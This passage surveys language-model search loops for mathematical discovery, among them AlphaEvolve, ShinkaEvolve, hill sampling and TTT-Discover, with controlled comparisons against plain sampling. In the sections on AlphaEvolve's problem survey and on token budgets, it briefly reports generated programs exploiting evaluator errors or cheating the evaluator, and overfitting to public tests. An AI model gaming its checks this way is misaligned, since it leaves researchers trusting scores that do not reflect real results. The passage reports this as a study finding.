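Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly, using their own search loop on a related problem about graphs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on code matched the best known result after an average of 796 calls, compared with 1,488 for a 400-billion-parameter model. With three runs per model and large differences between runs, this doesn't show that the smaller model was better, but it gives no sign that size helped. An 8-billion-parameter model failed in all three runs, even with 10,000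 calls in each, because it often ignored instructions for formatting its programs.

Zhai and colleagues' loop needs far fewer calls to the model than FunSearch because the model marks parts of its program as adjustable and ordinary software tries out the settings. The loop found a 512-point cap set in three of five runs. However, the prompt told the model to compare coordinates with their mirror images, a relation already known to be useful from FunSearch's published program, so part of the improvement may come from this hint.

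FunSearch made up for its model's limits with a very large number of attempts, using about two million programs to find the complete set of 3,003 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that repeating such an experiment with StarCoder would take two days on 15 graphics processors and 160 parallel evaluators, and cost $800 to $1,400. That allows an average of about 14 seconds to score each program. If scoring each one took an hour, the same evaluators would need about 17 months.

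## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs for mathematics and engineering

AlphaEvolve, which succeeded FunSearch in 2025, needs thousands of candidates rather than the millions FunSearch needed, so it can spend hours scoring each one. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, put the practical limit at around 100 hours of computing per candidate. AlphaEvolve can also edit a whole file of several hundred lines, compared with at most 20 lines in FunSearch.

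### One turn of the loop

The user supplies a program and a function that scores it, and marks the blocks of code that the model may change. The starting program can be very crude as long as it runs. The code outside the marked blocks stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton.

For the problem of packing ten circles into a square, the starting program might place the circles on a grid and nudge them at random. One turn of the loop then goes as follows:

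1. The loop draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs to serve as inspirations.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the user has provided, such as equations or a relevant paper.
3. The model replies with an edit, which consists of an exact passage from the parent and new code to replace it. It might replace the random nudges with a step that pushes the two closest circles apart.
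4. The evaluator runs the edited program and measures the radius that its packing allows.
5. The loop stores the new program with its score, and later turns can use it as a parent or an inspiration.

Many turns of the loop run at the same time, so one slow evaluation doesn't delay the rest. The model also writes some of the instructions in its own prompts, and the loop evolves these instructions in a separate database.

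The 2025 experiments used two models. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced many candidates, and the stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, produced fewer but better ones.

The evaluator can work in stages, running slow tests only on programs that pass a quick one. If the quick test takes a minute, the full test takes an hour and 5% of programs pass the quick test, then testing 1,000 programs takes about 67 hours of computing instead of 1,000.

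A user can also supply several scores, such as a program's speed and its memory use. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improved results even on the one score they cared about. They suggest that programs with different strengths tend to work in different ways, so a prompt that includes several of them leads the model to more varied ideas. Another language model can score qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity.

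AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites, a method from evolutionary computing, with the separate islands that FunSearch used. MAP-Elites keeps the candidates varied by sorting them into kinds and storing the best of each kind. Suppose the kinds are short programs and long programs. MAP-Elites would keep a short program that reaches a radius of 0.143 even if twenty long ones have reached 0.146, provided no other short program does better. A later edit to the short program might produce a better result than any of the long ones.

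### Programs that search

Each FunSearch program produced one construction. AlphaEvolve can instead evolve programs that search for constructions. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this "search mode". Each program receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is the score of the best construction it finds.

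A call to a language model takes much more time and money than scoring a packing of circles. In search mode, one call produces a program that can test millions of packings without calling the model again. If 5,000 programs each test a million packings, the system has tested five billion with 5,000 samples from the model. Some of AlphaEvolve's reduction in samples relative to FunSearch comes from moving trial and error out of the model and into ordinary software, so the two sample counts are not directly comparable.

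The model also writes a program that searches for good circle positions, instead of giving the positions itself. Different methods suit different stages of the search. Early programs tend to make large improvements to a random starting point, and later ones make fine adjustments to a construction that is already good. The final result often comes from a chain of these programs, each starting where the last one stopped.

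People can rarely learn much by reading these search programs, although they can still study the constructions the programs produce. To find general patterns, Georgiev and colleagues used a "generalizer mode", which scores a program on many sizes of the same problem, so a program must contain a rule that works across sizes to do well. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build an object directly are better for highly symmetric problems, and search programs for problems whose best solution has little symmetry.

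### From 49 multiplications to 48

Matrix multiplication combines two grids of numbers into a third. For two-by-two matrices, each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products, so the usual method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has entries a and the second has entries b, two of his seven products are

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

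Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top-right entry of the answer. Both products also contribute to other entries, which is how seven products can replace eight.

The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two grid of two-by-two blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. A method that needed only 48 could also be applied to blocks, and the reduction would grow with the size of the matrices. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which would take six levels of blocks, it would need about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

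Such a method repeatedly multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, then adds multiples of each product to the entries of the answer. For four-by-four matrices, each multiplication needs 48 weights (16 for each input matrix and 16 for the answer), so a method with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights. Mathematicians call this list of weights a decomposition.

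To check a decomposition, a computer expands all the products and collects terms. Each matrix has 16 entries and so does the answer, which gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients to check. Exactly 64 must equal 1, and the rest must equal 0.

Numerical methods find weights such as 0.4998, which make the coefficients only nearly right. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer, so a decomposition counted only if it was exact. It scored each program on the fewest multiplications the program reached and on the fraction of random starts that reached that number. The fraction gave partial credit, so a program that reached 49 multiplications on 30% of its starts scored better than one that did so on 10%, even though neither had reached 48.

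The search began with a standard optimiser, which starts from random weights, measures the error in the resulting product and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It already allowed complex numbers, which extend ordinary numbers with a square root of −1. Over 15 successive edits, the model changed how the optimiser chose its starting weights, adjusted them and calculated the error. The new version added random noise to the weights, with less noise as the run went on, and sometimes replaced weights with random values. It penalised very large weights. It also penalised weights far from an integer or half-integer, and this penalty grew during the run.

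Most of these are familiar machine-learning techniques, and the model needed to propose only one edit at a time. Some of the 15 edits may not have helped, since a harmless change can remain in a program that later improves for another reason.

The evolved optimiser found a decomposition with 48 multiplications for complex matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system built specially for this kind of problem, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known count for 13 other matrix sizes. For example, it multiplied a three-by-four matrix by a four-by-seven one with 63 multiplications instead of 66. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program, but the 48-multiplication result came from a simple starting program.

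The complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) found a change of coordinates that makes all the weights in AlphaEvolve's decomposition rational. They also point out that an earlier work had announced a similar 48-multiplication result.

Nobody has since found a method with 47 multiplications that works for ordinary numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists whether one exists as an unsolved problem, and University of Lille researchers also give 48 as the best known count in their catalogue of such methods. Agarwal's *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (September 2026) proved that any shorter decomposition must differ from a particular rational 48-term one in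 at least 13 of its terms. A search loop that started from this decomposition therefore couldn't find a shorter method by changing only a few terms.

For three-by-three matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the existing record of 23 multiplications. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) later gave a proof that 23 is the minimum in arithmetic with only 0 and 1.

### Over 50 problems in mathematics

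Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, starting each time from a simple or random construction. In about 75% of cases it matched the best known construction, and in about 20% it found a better one. Many of the constructions it matched probably cannot be improved.

The improvements varied a lot in size. On Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets, the best known bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In a problem about packing equal hexagons into a larger one, the larger hexagon's side shrank from 4 to 3.942.

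The best-known improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres. A computer can check the arrangement by confirming that each of the 175,528 pairs of outer spheres is at least 60 degrees apart, as measured from the center of the central sphere.

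The previous record was 592. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, it belonged to Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University, who also set records in 10 and 14 dimensions that AlphaEvolve did not beat.

AlphaEvolve's record of 593 spheres lasted less than a year. In April 2026, Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) announced an arrangement of 604, found by AI agents that shared ideas and built on one another's partial results. This improved the record by 11 spheres, whereas AlphaEvolve had improved it by one.

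Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, suggest that searches of this kind get stuck because they usually begin from one way of describing the object, such as a list of coordinates. An arrangement that seems full in one description may have room in another. Their system of agents looked for new descriptions as well as new arrangements, and it improved the record in 19 dimensions, the lowest of which was 25. In dimension 25, it shifted a layer of 552 points to make room for one more.

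Georgiev and colleagues extended the survey to 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and improved several. Preparation averaged a few hours at most per problem, so a small team could cover many areas of mathematics. The researchers think experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but would have needed much longer to set up each problem.

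AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on the choice of score. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for near misses, so the researchers used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve sometimes did badly on problems without a smooth score like this, and it sometimes exploited errors in the evaluator. A high score is also not a general proof, although in one case the researchers used other AI systems to prove and formally check a pattern that AlphaEvolve had found.

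### Gains in Google's systems and elsewhere

Google's engineers used the same loop on problems where the score measured efficiency, such as deciding which machine in a data centre should run a new job. A machine that is out of memory can't take more jobs, even if most of its processors are free, so a bad choice leaves capacity unused.

AlphaEvolve found a short rule for ranking the machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

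−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.5, and scores −5.8. The rule picks the first machine, because the job would leave the second with 18 free processors and little memory for other jobs to use with them.

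The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the engineers tested the rule on more recent workloads before deploying it. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the rule had already run for more than a year.

The rule can't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because other software first removes every machine that can't run the job. The engineers set a similar restriction when they used AlphaEvolve on a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini. The model could change how the routine divided the matrices into blocks, but not the calculation itself. The new way of dividing them made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The engineers held back half of the matrix shapes from the search to test whether the method worked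 on new ones.

In other work, the loop could change the code more freely, so the engineers needed stronger checks. AlphaEvolve sped up one version of the attention routine FlashAttention by 32%. The evaluator compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every input. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although other software independently found the same simplification later in the design process.

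By May 2026, people were using AlphaEvolve well beyond Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports these results, among others:

| Use | Result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A neural network's rate of finding workable solutions rose from 14% to over 88% |
| Designing circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor | Error 10 times lower than with earlier optimised circuits |
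| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Training a large model at Klarna, a payments company | Twice the speed, with better model quality |
| Planning routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient routes |
| Simulating molecules at Schrödinger, a software company | About 4 times the speed in training and use |

The company also regularly used AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind lists only successes, so these figures show how large the gains can be but not how often the loop produces them.

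### The effect of a stronger model

Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them and running the search three times for each version. One version always gave the model the original program instead of its best earlier ones. Another left the background information out of the prompt. Both changes made the results worse on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

On matrix multiplication, the researchers also tried using only a small model, allowing edits only to the part of the program that measured error, and switching off the instructions that the model wrote for itself. Each change made the results worse too. The tests show that AlphaEvolve's parts work better together, but they compare it only with weakened versions of itself, and simpler methods have since matched it on some problems.

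AlphaEvolve benefited from stronger models, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. Georgiev and colleagues studied this benefit on a problem about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. They compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to reach a given result but still cost far less overall, and many runs with it beat the published record for a few dollars.

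On harder problems the cheap model needed still more calls, and on one it never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one. The researchers suggest that a weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, add variety to the search.

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, found a similar division of labour. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to fill grids with as many ones as possible while avoiding any three rows and three columns whose nine crossings are all ones. Their search ran for at least 300 iterations on each of 51 grid sizes and cost less than $30 per size. It settled the exact maximum for three sizes for the first time, but matched the known maximum on only four of the seven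 sizes that mathematicians had already solved.

Bhan and colleagues found that cheap models could write a good basic program, but that the last improvements needed a stronger model. They always brought in the stronger model later in the run, however, so they didn't test whether the cheap models would have made the same improvements with more time.

### Expert hints and known ideas

A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. If the plane has q² points and q is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^(3/2) of them.

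When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve this problem without hints, its sets left out only about q log q points. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points out of 104 million, compared with just over a million in the known constructions. They then repeated the experiment, telling the model what size was possible but not how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that matched the known result.

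The model could therefore write the better programs, but the first run's automatic feedback had not led it to them. A hint from a person, containing a single fact, did so, perhaps by prompting more ambitious attempts or the use of constructions from the model's training data.

Expert advice also helped in most of the other problems, and Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In three dimensions, its first Nikodym sets used surfaces that were too complicated to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified them by hand, added ideas from probability and obtained a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

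The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", which nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too long to work out. The 48-multiplication method is one example, since the model reached it by combining common techniques. The researchers think AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. But it is hard to tell in advance which problems are within reach, and people had been trying to beat 49 multiplications for 56 years.

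The limit may also depend on the model. A deeper question about matrix multiplication is how fast the number of operations must grow with the size of the matrices. For n-by-n matrices, the usual method takes about n³ operations and AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications takes about n^2.79, but theorists had long had methods below n^2.38. In 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^(9/4), or n^2.25, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it and makes it explicit. In November OpenAI released a manuscript, written mainly by an internal model, with an argument that no method can do better (凤凰网, *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核*, 2026). The manuscript belongs to a collection that OpenAI describes as raw research data rather than finished papers, and the results in it took the model about three hours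 of thinking time each on average. Proving such a lower bound requires ruling out every faster method, which AlphaEvolve cannot do by building and scoring examples.

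## Controlled tests of evolutionary search against plain sampling

The search method, the model, the way people formulated the problem and the number of attempts can all contribute to a record set by a search loop. To separate their effects, several groups have tested systems like AlphaEvolve against much simpler methods on the same problems, with the same models and budgets.

### Nine problems at $20 each

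In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind from Sakana AI. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

They compared it with two simple methods. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt about 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling adds a little feedback by generating 20 programs, then including three of them, with their scores, in each request for the next 20. It picks the three at random from the programs that ran, regardless of score, and starts over after ten rounds.

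Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. All three methods reached the same value on two problems. ShinkaEvolve beat both simple methods on three, including packing 26 circles of any size into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so some of these results could be due to luck.

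The strongest evidence for evolutionary search is the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres and both simple methods reached only 438. Evolution probably accounts for some of this gap, since AlphaEvolve did worse on the problem without its earlier programs. But evolution alone can't explain the gap, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, and ShinkaEvolve, which is also evolutionary, reached only 402.

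Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern outside mathematics. They tested ten optimisation problems from AtCoder contests, with 50 programs each, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling did so in only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so the researchers had to let both simple methods use error messages to debug their code.

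The researchers also tested systems that design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. Each scaffold's score came from three passes over 30 questions. The researchers estimated that noise gives such a score a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points, so the best-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is. On a new set of questions, every automatically designed scaffold did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. But when the researchers retested the most promising candidates more thoroughly, independent sampling produced a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

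### The problem's formulation

One of the nine problems concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a greatest distance from zero at which it is still negative, and the aim is to make the product of the two distances as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with a function built from four terms. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521 by adjusting the coefficients of the same four terms.

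Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. If 0.3521 is about the best that four terms allow, no search method could have found the better function in the original search space.

Restricting the search space had the opposite effect. When the researchers capped the radius of each circle at 0.1 in the 26-circle problem, all three methods stopped at a total radius of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 for the best packings without the cap.

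The search method can still matter when the formulation is good. The first autocorrelation inequality concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, and the formulation lets the function have any number of steps. The three methods reached values between 1.519 and 1.535, where lower is better. Later systems reached about 1.503, so the $20 searches stopped well short of what the formulation allows.

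Prompts can also distort a comparison. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the 26 circles includes expert advice, such as varying their sizes and placing some at the corners. With this prompt, it found its best packing in all three runs, but with a plain prompt it did so in only one of three. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes.

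### Counting tokens instead of programs

Researchers often give two methods equal budgets by letting each produce the same number of programs. However, an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, which tend to grow during the run, so each new program requires more tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs of three open-source systems on five tasks. The evolutionary systems used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. Sampling can therefore produce about six programs with the tokens an evolutionary system uses for one.

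Evolution's advantage over plain sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, with equal token budgets and after the researchers removed programs that cheated the evaluator. In one of the 12, sampling was slightly ahead. The other three combinations all involved the Heilbronn problem, in which points must be placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Evolution's advantage on that problem was 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues explain that a good arrangement of points can be improved through a long series of edits, whereas on the other tasks a fresh program is almost as good.

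An advantage below 5% can matter a lot in mathematics. On the 26-circle problem, two of the three systems beat sampling by 4%, whereas AlphaEvolve's well-known improvement was only about 0.07%. In that experiment, evolution would have come close to a record, but sampling would have fallen far short, and doubling the number of samples no longer raised its score.

The model affects the size of this advantage. Most of these runs used GPT-5 mini, whose independent samples would have reached a total radius of about 2.5, judging by the 4% margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 by independent sampling in the $20 tests, though with a different prompt. The comparison by tokens also slightly favours sampling, because the matched budget ran out early in the evolutionary runs, while they were still improving.

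Another problem is that many studies run each system only once. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same research group ran each system 40 times per task, for 200 rounds each time. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the system EvoX ranked last of three by the average result of a single run, but first by the best result of 40 runs. A system with erratic results can do badly in a typical run and still produce the best program over many runs.

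The best way to divide a fixed number of programs into runs also varied. On a task of scheduling work for language-model servers, with about 800 programs allowed, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. A comparison that fixes the number of rounds in advance could therefore favor either system, depending on the number chosen.

### How elaborate the loop needs to be

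Simple methods can include feedback too. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used about the simplest evolutionary search possible. It keeps only the best program so far, with no islands or other programs to add variety. In their main version, the model writes 512 edits of this program, and the highest-scoring edit replaces it if it scores at least as well.

Using an open model of 20 billion parameters, hill sampling produced the best published packing of 26 circles. It took 14 rounds and less than five hours on eight graphics processors, and beat the previous record by less than a hundred-millionth. Hill sampling also beat repeated sampling from the starting program on this problem. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, the two methods did about equally well, and neither came close to AlphaEvolve's result.

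In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found more benefit from a complex search method. Their system keeps several islands and a varied archive, and shows the model both a program's ancestors and other programs for inspiration. They compared it with a basic evolutionary loop and with repeated requests that contained no earlier results. On a packing problem with 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published score. With 26 circles, the basic loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up. The results come from three runs each and are measured in evaluations rather than tokens, so the full system's larger prompts may account for part of its advantage.

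Search length may explain some of the disagreement. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of earlier programs that a loop could store, from 70 to 10,000. The loop with the small store improved faster during roughly the first 20,000 programs, because it returned to the best ones more often. After that it made little progress, and the loop with the large store overtook it. The hill-sampling record needed only about 7,000 programs, so the search was short enough for variety to matter less.

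### What changes during a run

Final scores can't show whether a loop found a new algorithm or adjusted an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program in 121 runs of 100 rounds each, covering four evolutionary systems, five models and 16 tasks. The final program typically had only four to six ancestors, so most rounds went to branches that contributed nothing to it.

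In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Most came back within a few rounds. Some of this may be reasonable, since a line that failed in one version can work in another, but it suggests that the model often retries ideas with no record that the loop has already dropped them. The share of copied lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, though some rise is expected because the pool of deleted lines keeps growing.

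The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with ordinary optimisation software. The software tested 24 combinations of settings per program without changing the algorithm. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one run on a Heilbronn problem, the best program after 100 rounds scored 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886.

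Much of the later work in these runs was therefore a slow and expensive way to tune numbers. The model still had to write the algorithm that the software tuned. The odds of improving a program's score were about 1.5 times as high for edits that changed its structure as for other edits, but the most common edits adjusted settings. Cheaper software could do the tuning, as it did in the X-evolve system's search for cap sets.

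Some gains also disappeared on new tests. For the AtCoder problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored each run's successive best programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs had improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

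To test whether breakthroughs were due to luck, the researchers reran the exact prompts behind 36 of them ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically scored 76% as high as the original. Much of the progress therefore came from the prompt, which the loop had built from earlier results, and the rest depended on a lucky sample.

### Which models are good at improving programs

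Improving an existing candidate solution may take a different skill from solving the problem outright. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models in the same search loop on eight tasks, including route planning, bin packing and finding equations that fit data. They measured each model's initial ability by its best of 12 answers written without feedback.

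Models with higher initial ability usually finished with better results, but some that started at similar levels finished far apart. On a 60-city route-planning task, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral-7B started at a similar level. Gemini kept improving its routes, while Mistral kept proposing very different ones without much benefit. Across the study, how often a model's proposals improved on their parents predicted the final result better than initial ability did. Proposing more unusual candidates did not by itself lead to better results.

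This finding partly follows from how the runs were measured, because a run that improves often tends to finish with a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they paired models of similar initial ability and let the one that was worse at improving candidates write a growing share of the proposals. Results fell steadily on route planning and bin packing, and less clearly on a task about improving prompts. AlphaEvolve's users had sometimes found that adding a cheaper model helped, so the effect of mixing models probably depends on which ones are used.

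The models in this study were old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may differ less in their skill at making small improvements. Still, the result suggests that the competence bound needs a different measure of competence, because a test of complete answers can underestimate a model that is unusually good at such improvements.

### Training the model during the search

In all the loops described so far, the model stays the same and only its prompts change. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time*) also trains the model on its own attempts while it works on a problem. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the loop picks eight starting points from its stored solutions and has the model write 64 attempts from each. Solutions rank higher if they scored well or led to others that did, and rarely tried ones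 get a bonus. After scoring the 512 attempts, the loop adjusts the model to make attempts like the best ones more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which can discourage risky ideas. Suppose one approach always scores 1, while another scores 5 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 1 and 0.05, so ordinary training prefers the safe approach, even though only the risky one can produce a 5. TTT-Discover instead maximises

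log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the score, E is the average over attempts and β controls how strongly the best scores count. If β is 2, the safe approach gets 2 and the risky one about 5.4, so training favours the risky one. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one makes late improvements too faint to learn from.

TTT-Discover, which costs about $500 per run, lowered the bound on Erdős's overlap problem to 0.380876, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, and set a record on the first autocorrelation inequality. It also wrote code for a matrix operation used in protein-structure prediction that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an NVIDIA H100. The best human entry in a programming competition took 1,371. TTT-Discover set no record on a second autocorrelation inequality, and it didn't clearly beat the best human code for another operation.

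The researchers gave plain sampling the same model and the same 25,600 attempts. On the Erdős problem, sampling alone reached 0.380906, already better than AlphaEvolve. On the matrix operation, its best program took 5,390 microseconds, slower than the fifth-best human entry. They then tested the effects of training and of reusing earlier solutions separately, with these results on their own timer:

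| | Model unchanged | Model trained during the search |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse of earlier solutions | 5,352 microseconds | 5,274 microseconds |
| Reuse of earlier solutions | 2,061 microseconds | 1,203 microseconds |

Reusing solutions brought most of the improvement, and training helped a lot only when combined with reuse. The training goal also mattered. With reuse and ordinary training on the average score, the best program took 1,986 microseconds, little better than with no training. These figures come from single runs on one problem.

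ThetaEvolve, which combines an evolutionary loop with more conventional reinforcement learning, also depends on reuse. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model that always started from the original program, it did worse than an untrained model in their full loop. With reuse, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a total radius of 2.52 on the 26 circles after 200 training steps, but only 2.25 after 600 steps without training. Training had much less room to improve the results of a model with 8 billion parameters, which reached 2.635986 with training and 2.635983 without it.

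Other experiments found no benefit from training, or only a brief one. Beck and colleagues trained models by adding random noise to their weights and moving the weights towards the versions that scored well. The average program improved, but the best was worse than with plain sampling. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), which also concerned fast code for graphics processors, performance peaked after one or two training steps and then declined. That study used only 320 attempts and left out some of TTT-Discover's safeguards. Its proposed explanation is that tasks with frequent, informative scores need little training.

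An unchanged model can also nearly match a trained one. On the Erdős problem, hill sampling with gpt-oss-20b reached 0.380882, which is 0.000006 worse than TTT-Discover's result with a model six times as large.

### The base model once its weights change

When a loop trains its model, "base model" could mean either the original model or the version that wrote the final answer. On the matrix operation, even the original model did much better by reusing solutions than by sampling alone with the same number of attempts, and training improved the loop's results further.

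A useful competence bound would let us predict the final result from the original model. Training makes this harder because it changes the model's chance of writing a given program during the search. One could still defend the bound, as with plain sampling, by saying that the final program came from the model, but that claim is compatible with any result.

Training a model on one problem can also improve its results on others. Wang and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained on circle packing on different mathematical problems, without further training. In the same loop, it did better on average than the original model. They didn't test it in single attempts, so it may have become better at improving programs without becoming better at solving problems outright.

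During the search, TTT-Discover's model learned from its own attempts and their scores, rather than from worked solutions as in distillation. The evaluator therefore helps improve the model as well as filter its attempts, but only if its scores separate better failures from worse ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit their method to problems with continuous scores, because a pass-or-fail evaluator gives the model nothing to learn from until an attempt succeeds.

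## Proof checkers: exact verdicts without partial credit

Mathematical proof seems a poor fit for a method like TTT-Discover, because a proof is either complete or not. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Most AI systems that write checkable proofs use Lean, a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. Lean can also check proofs of claims that scoring examples cannot settle, such as the claim that no better packing of ten circles exists.

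### What Lean verifies

Lean's kernel, a small program, makes the final decision on whether a proof establishes exactly the formal statement attached to it. The verdict's reliability does not depend on how often the model that wrote the proof makes mistakes. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean tracks every theorem that depends on one. Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem, so a grader can accept only proofs that have no gaps and use no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

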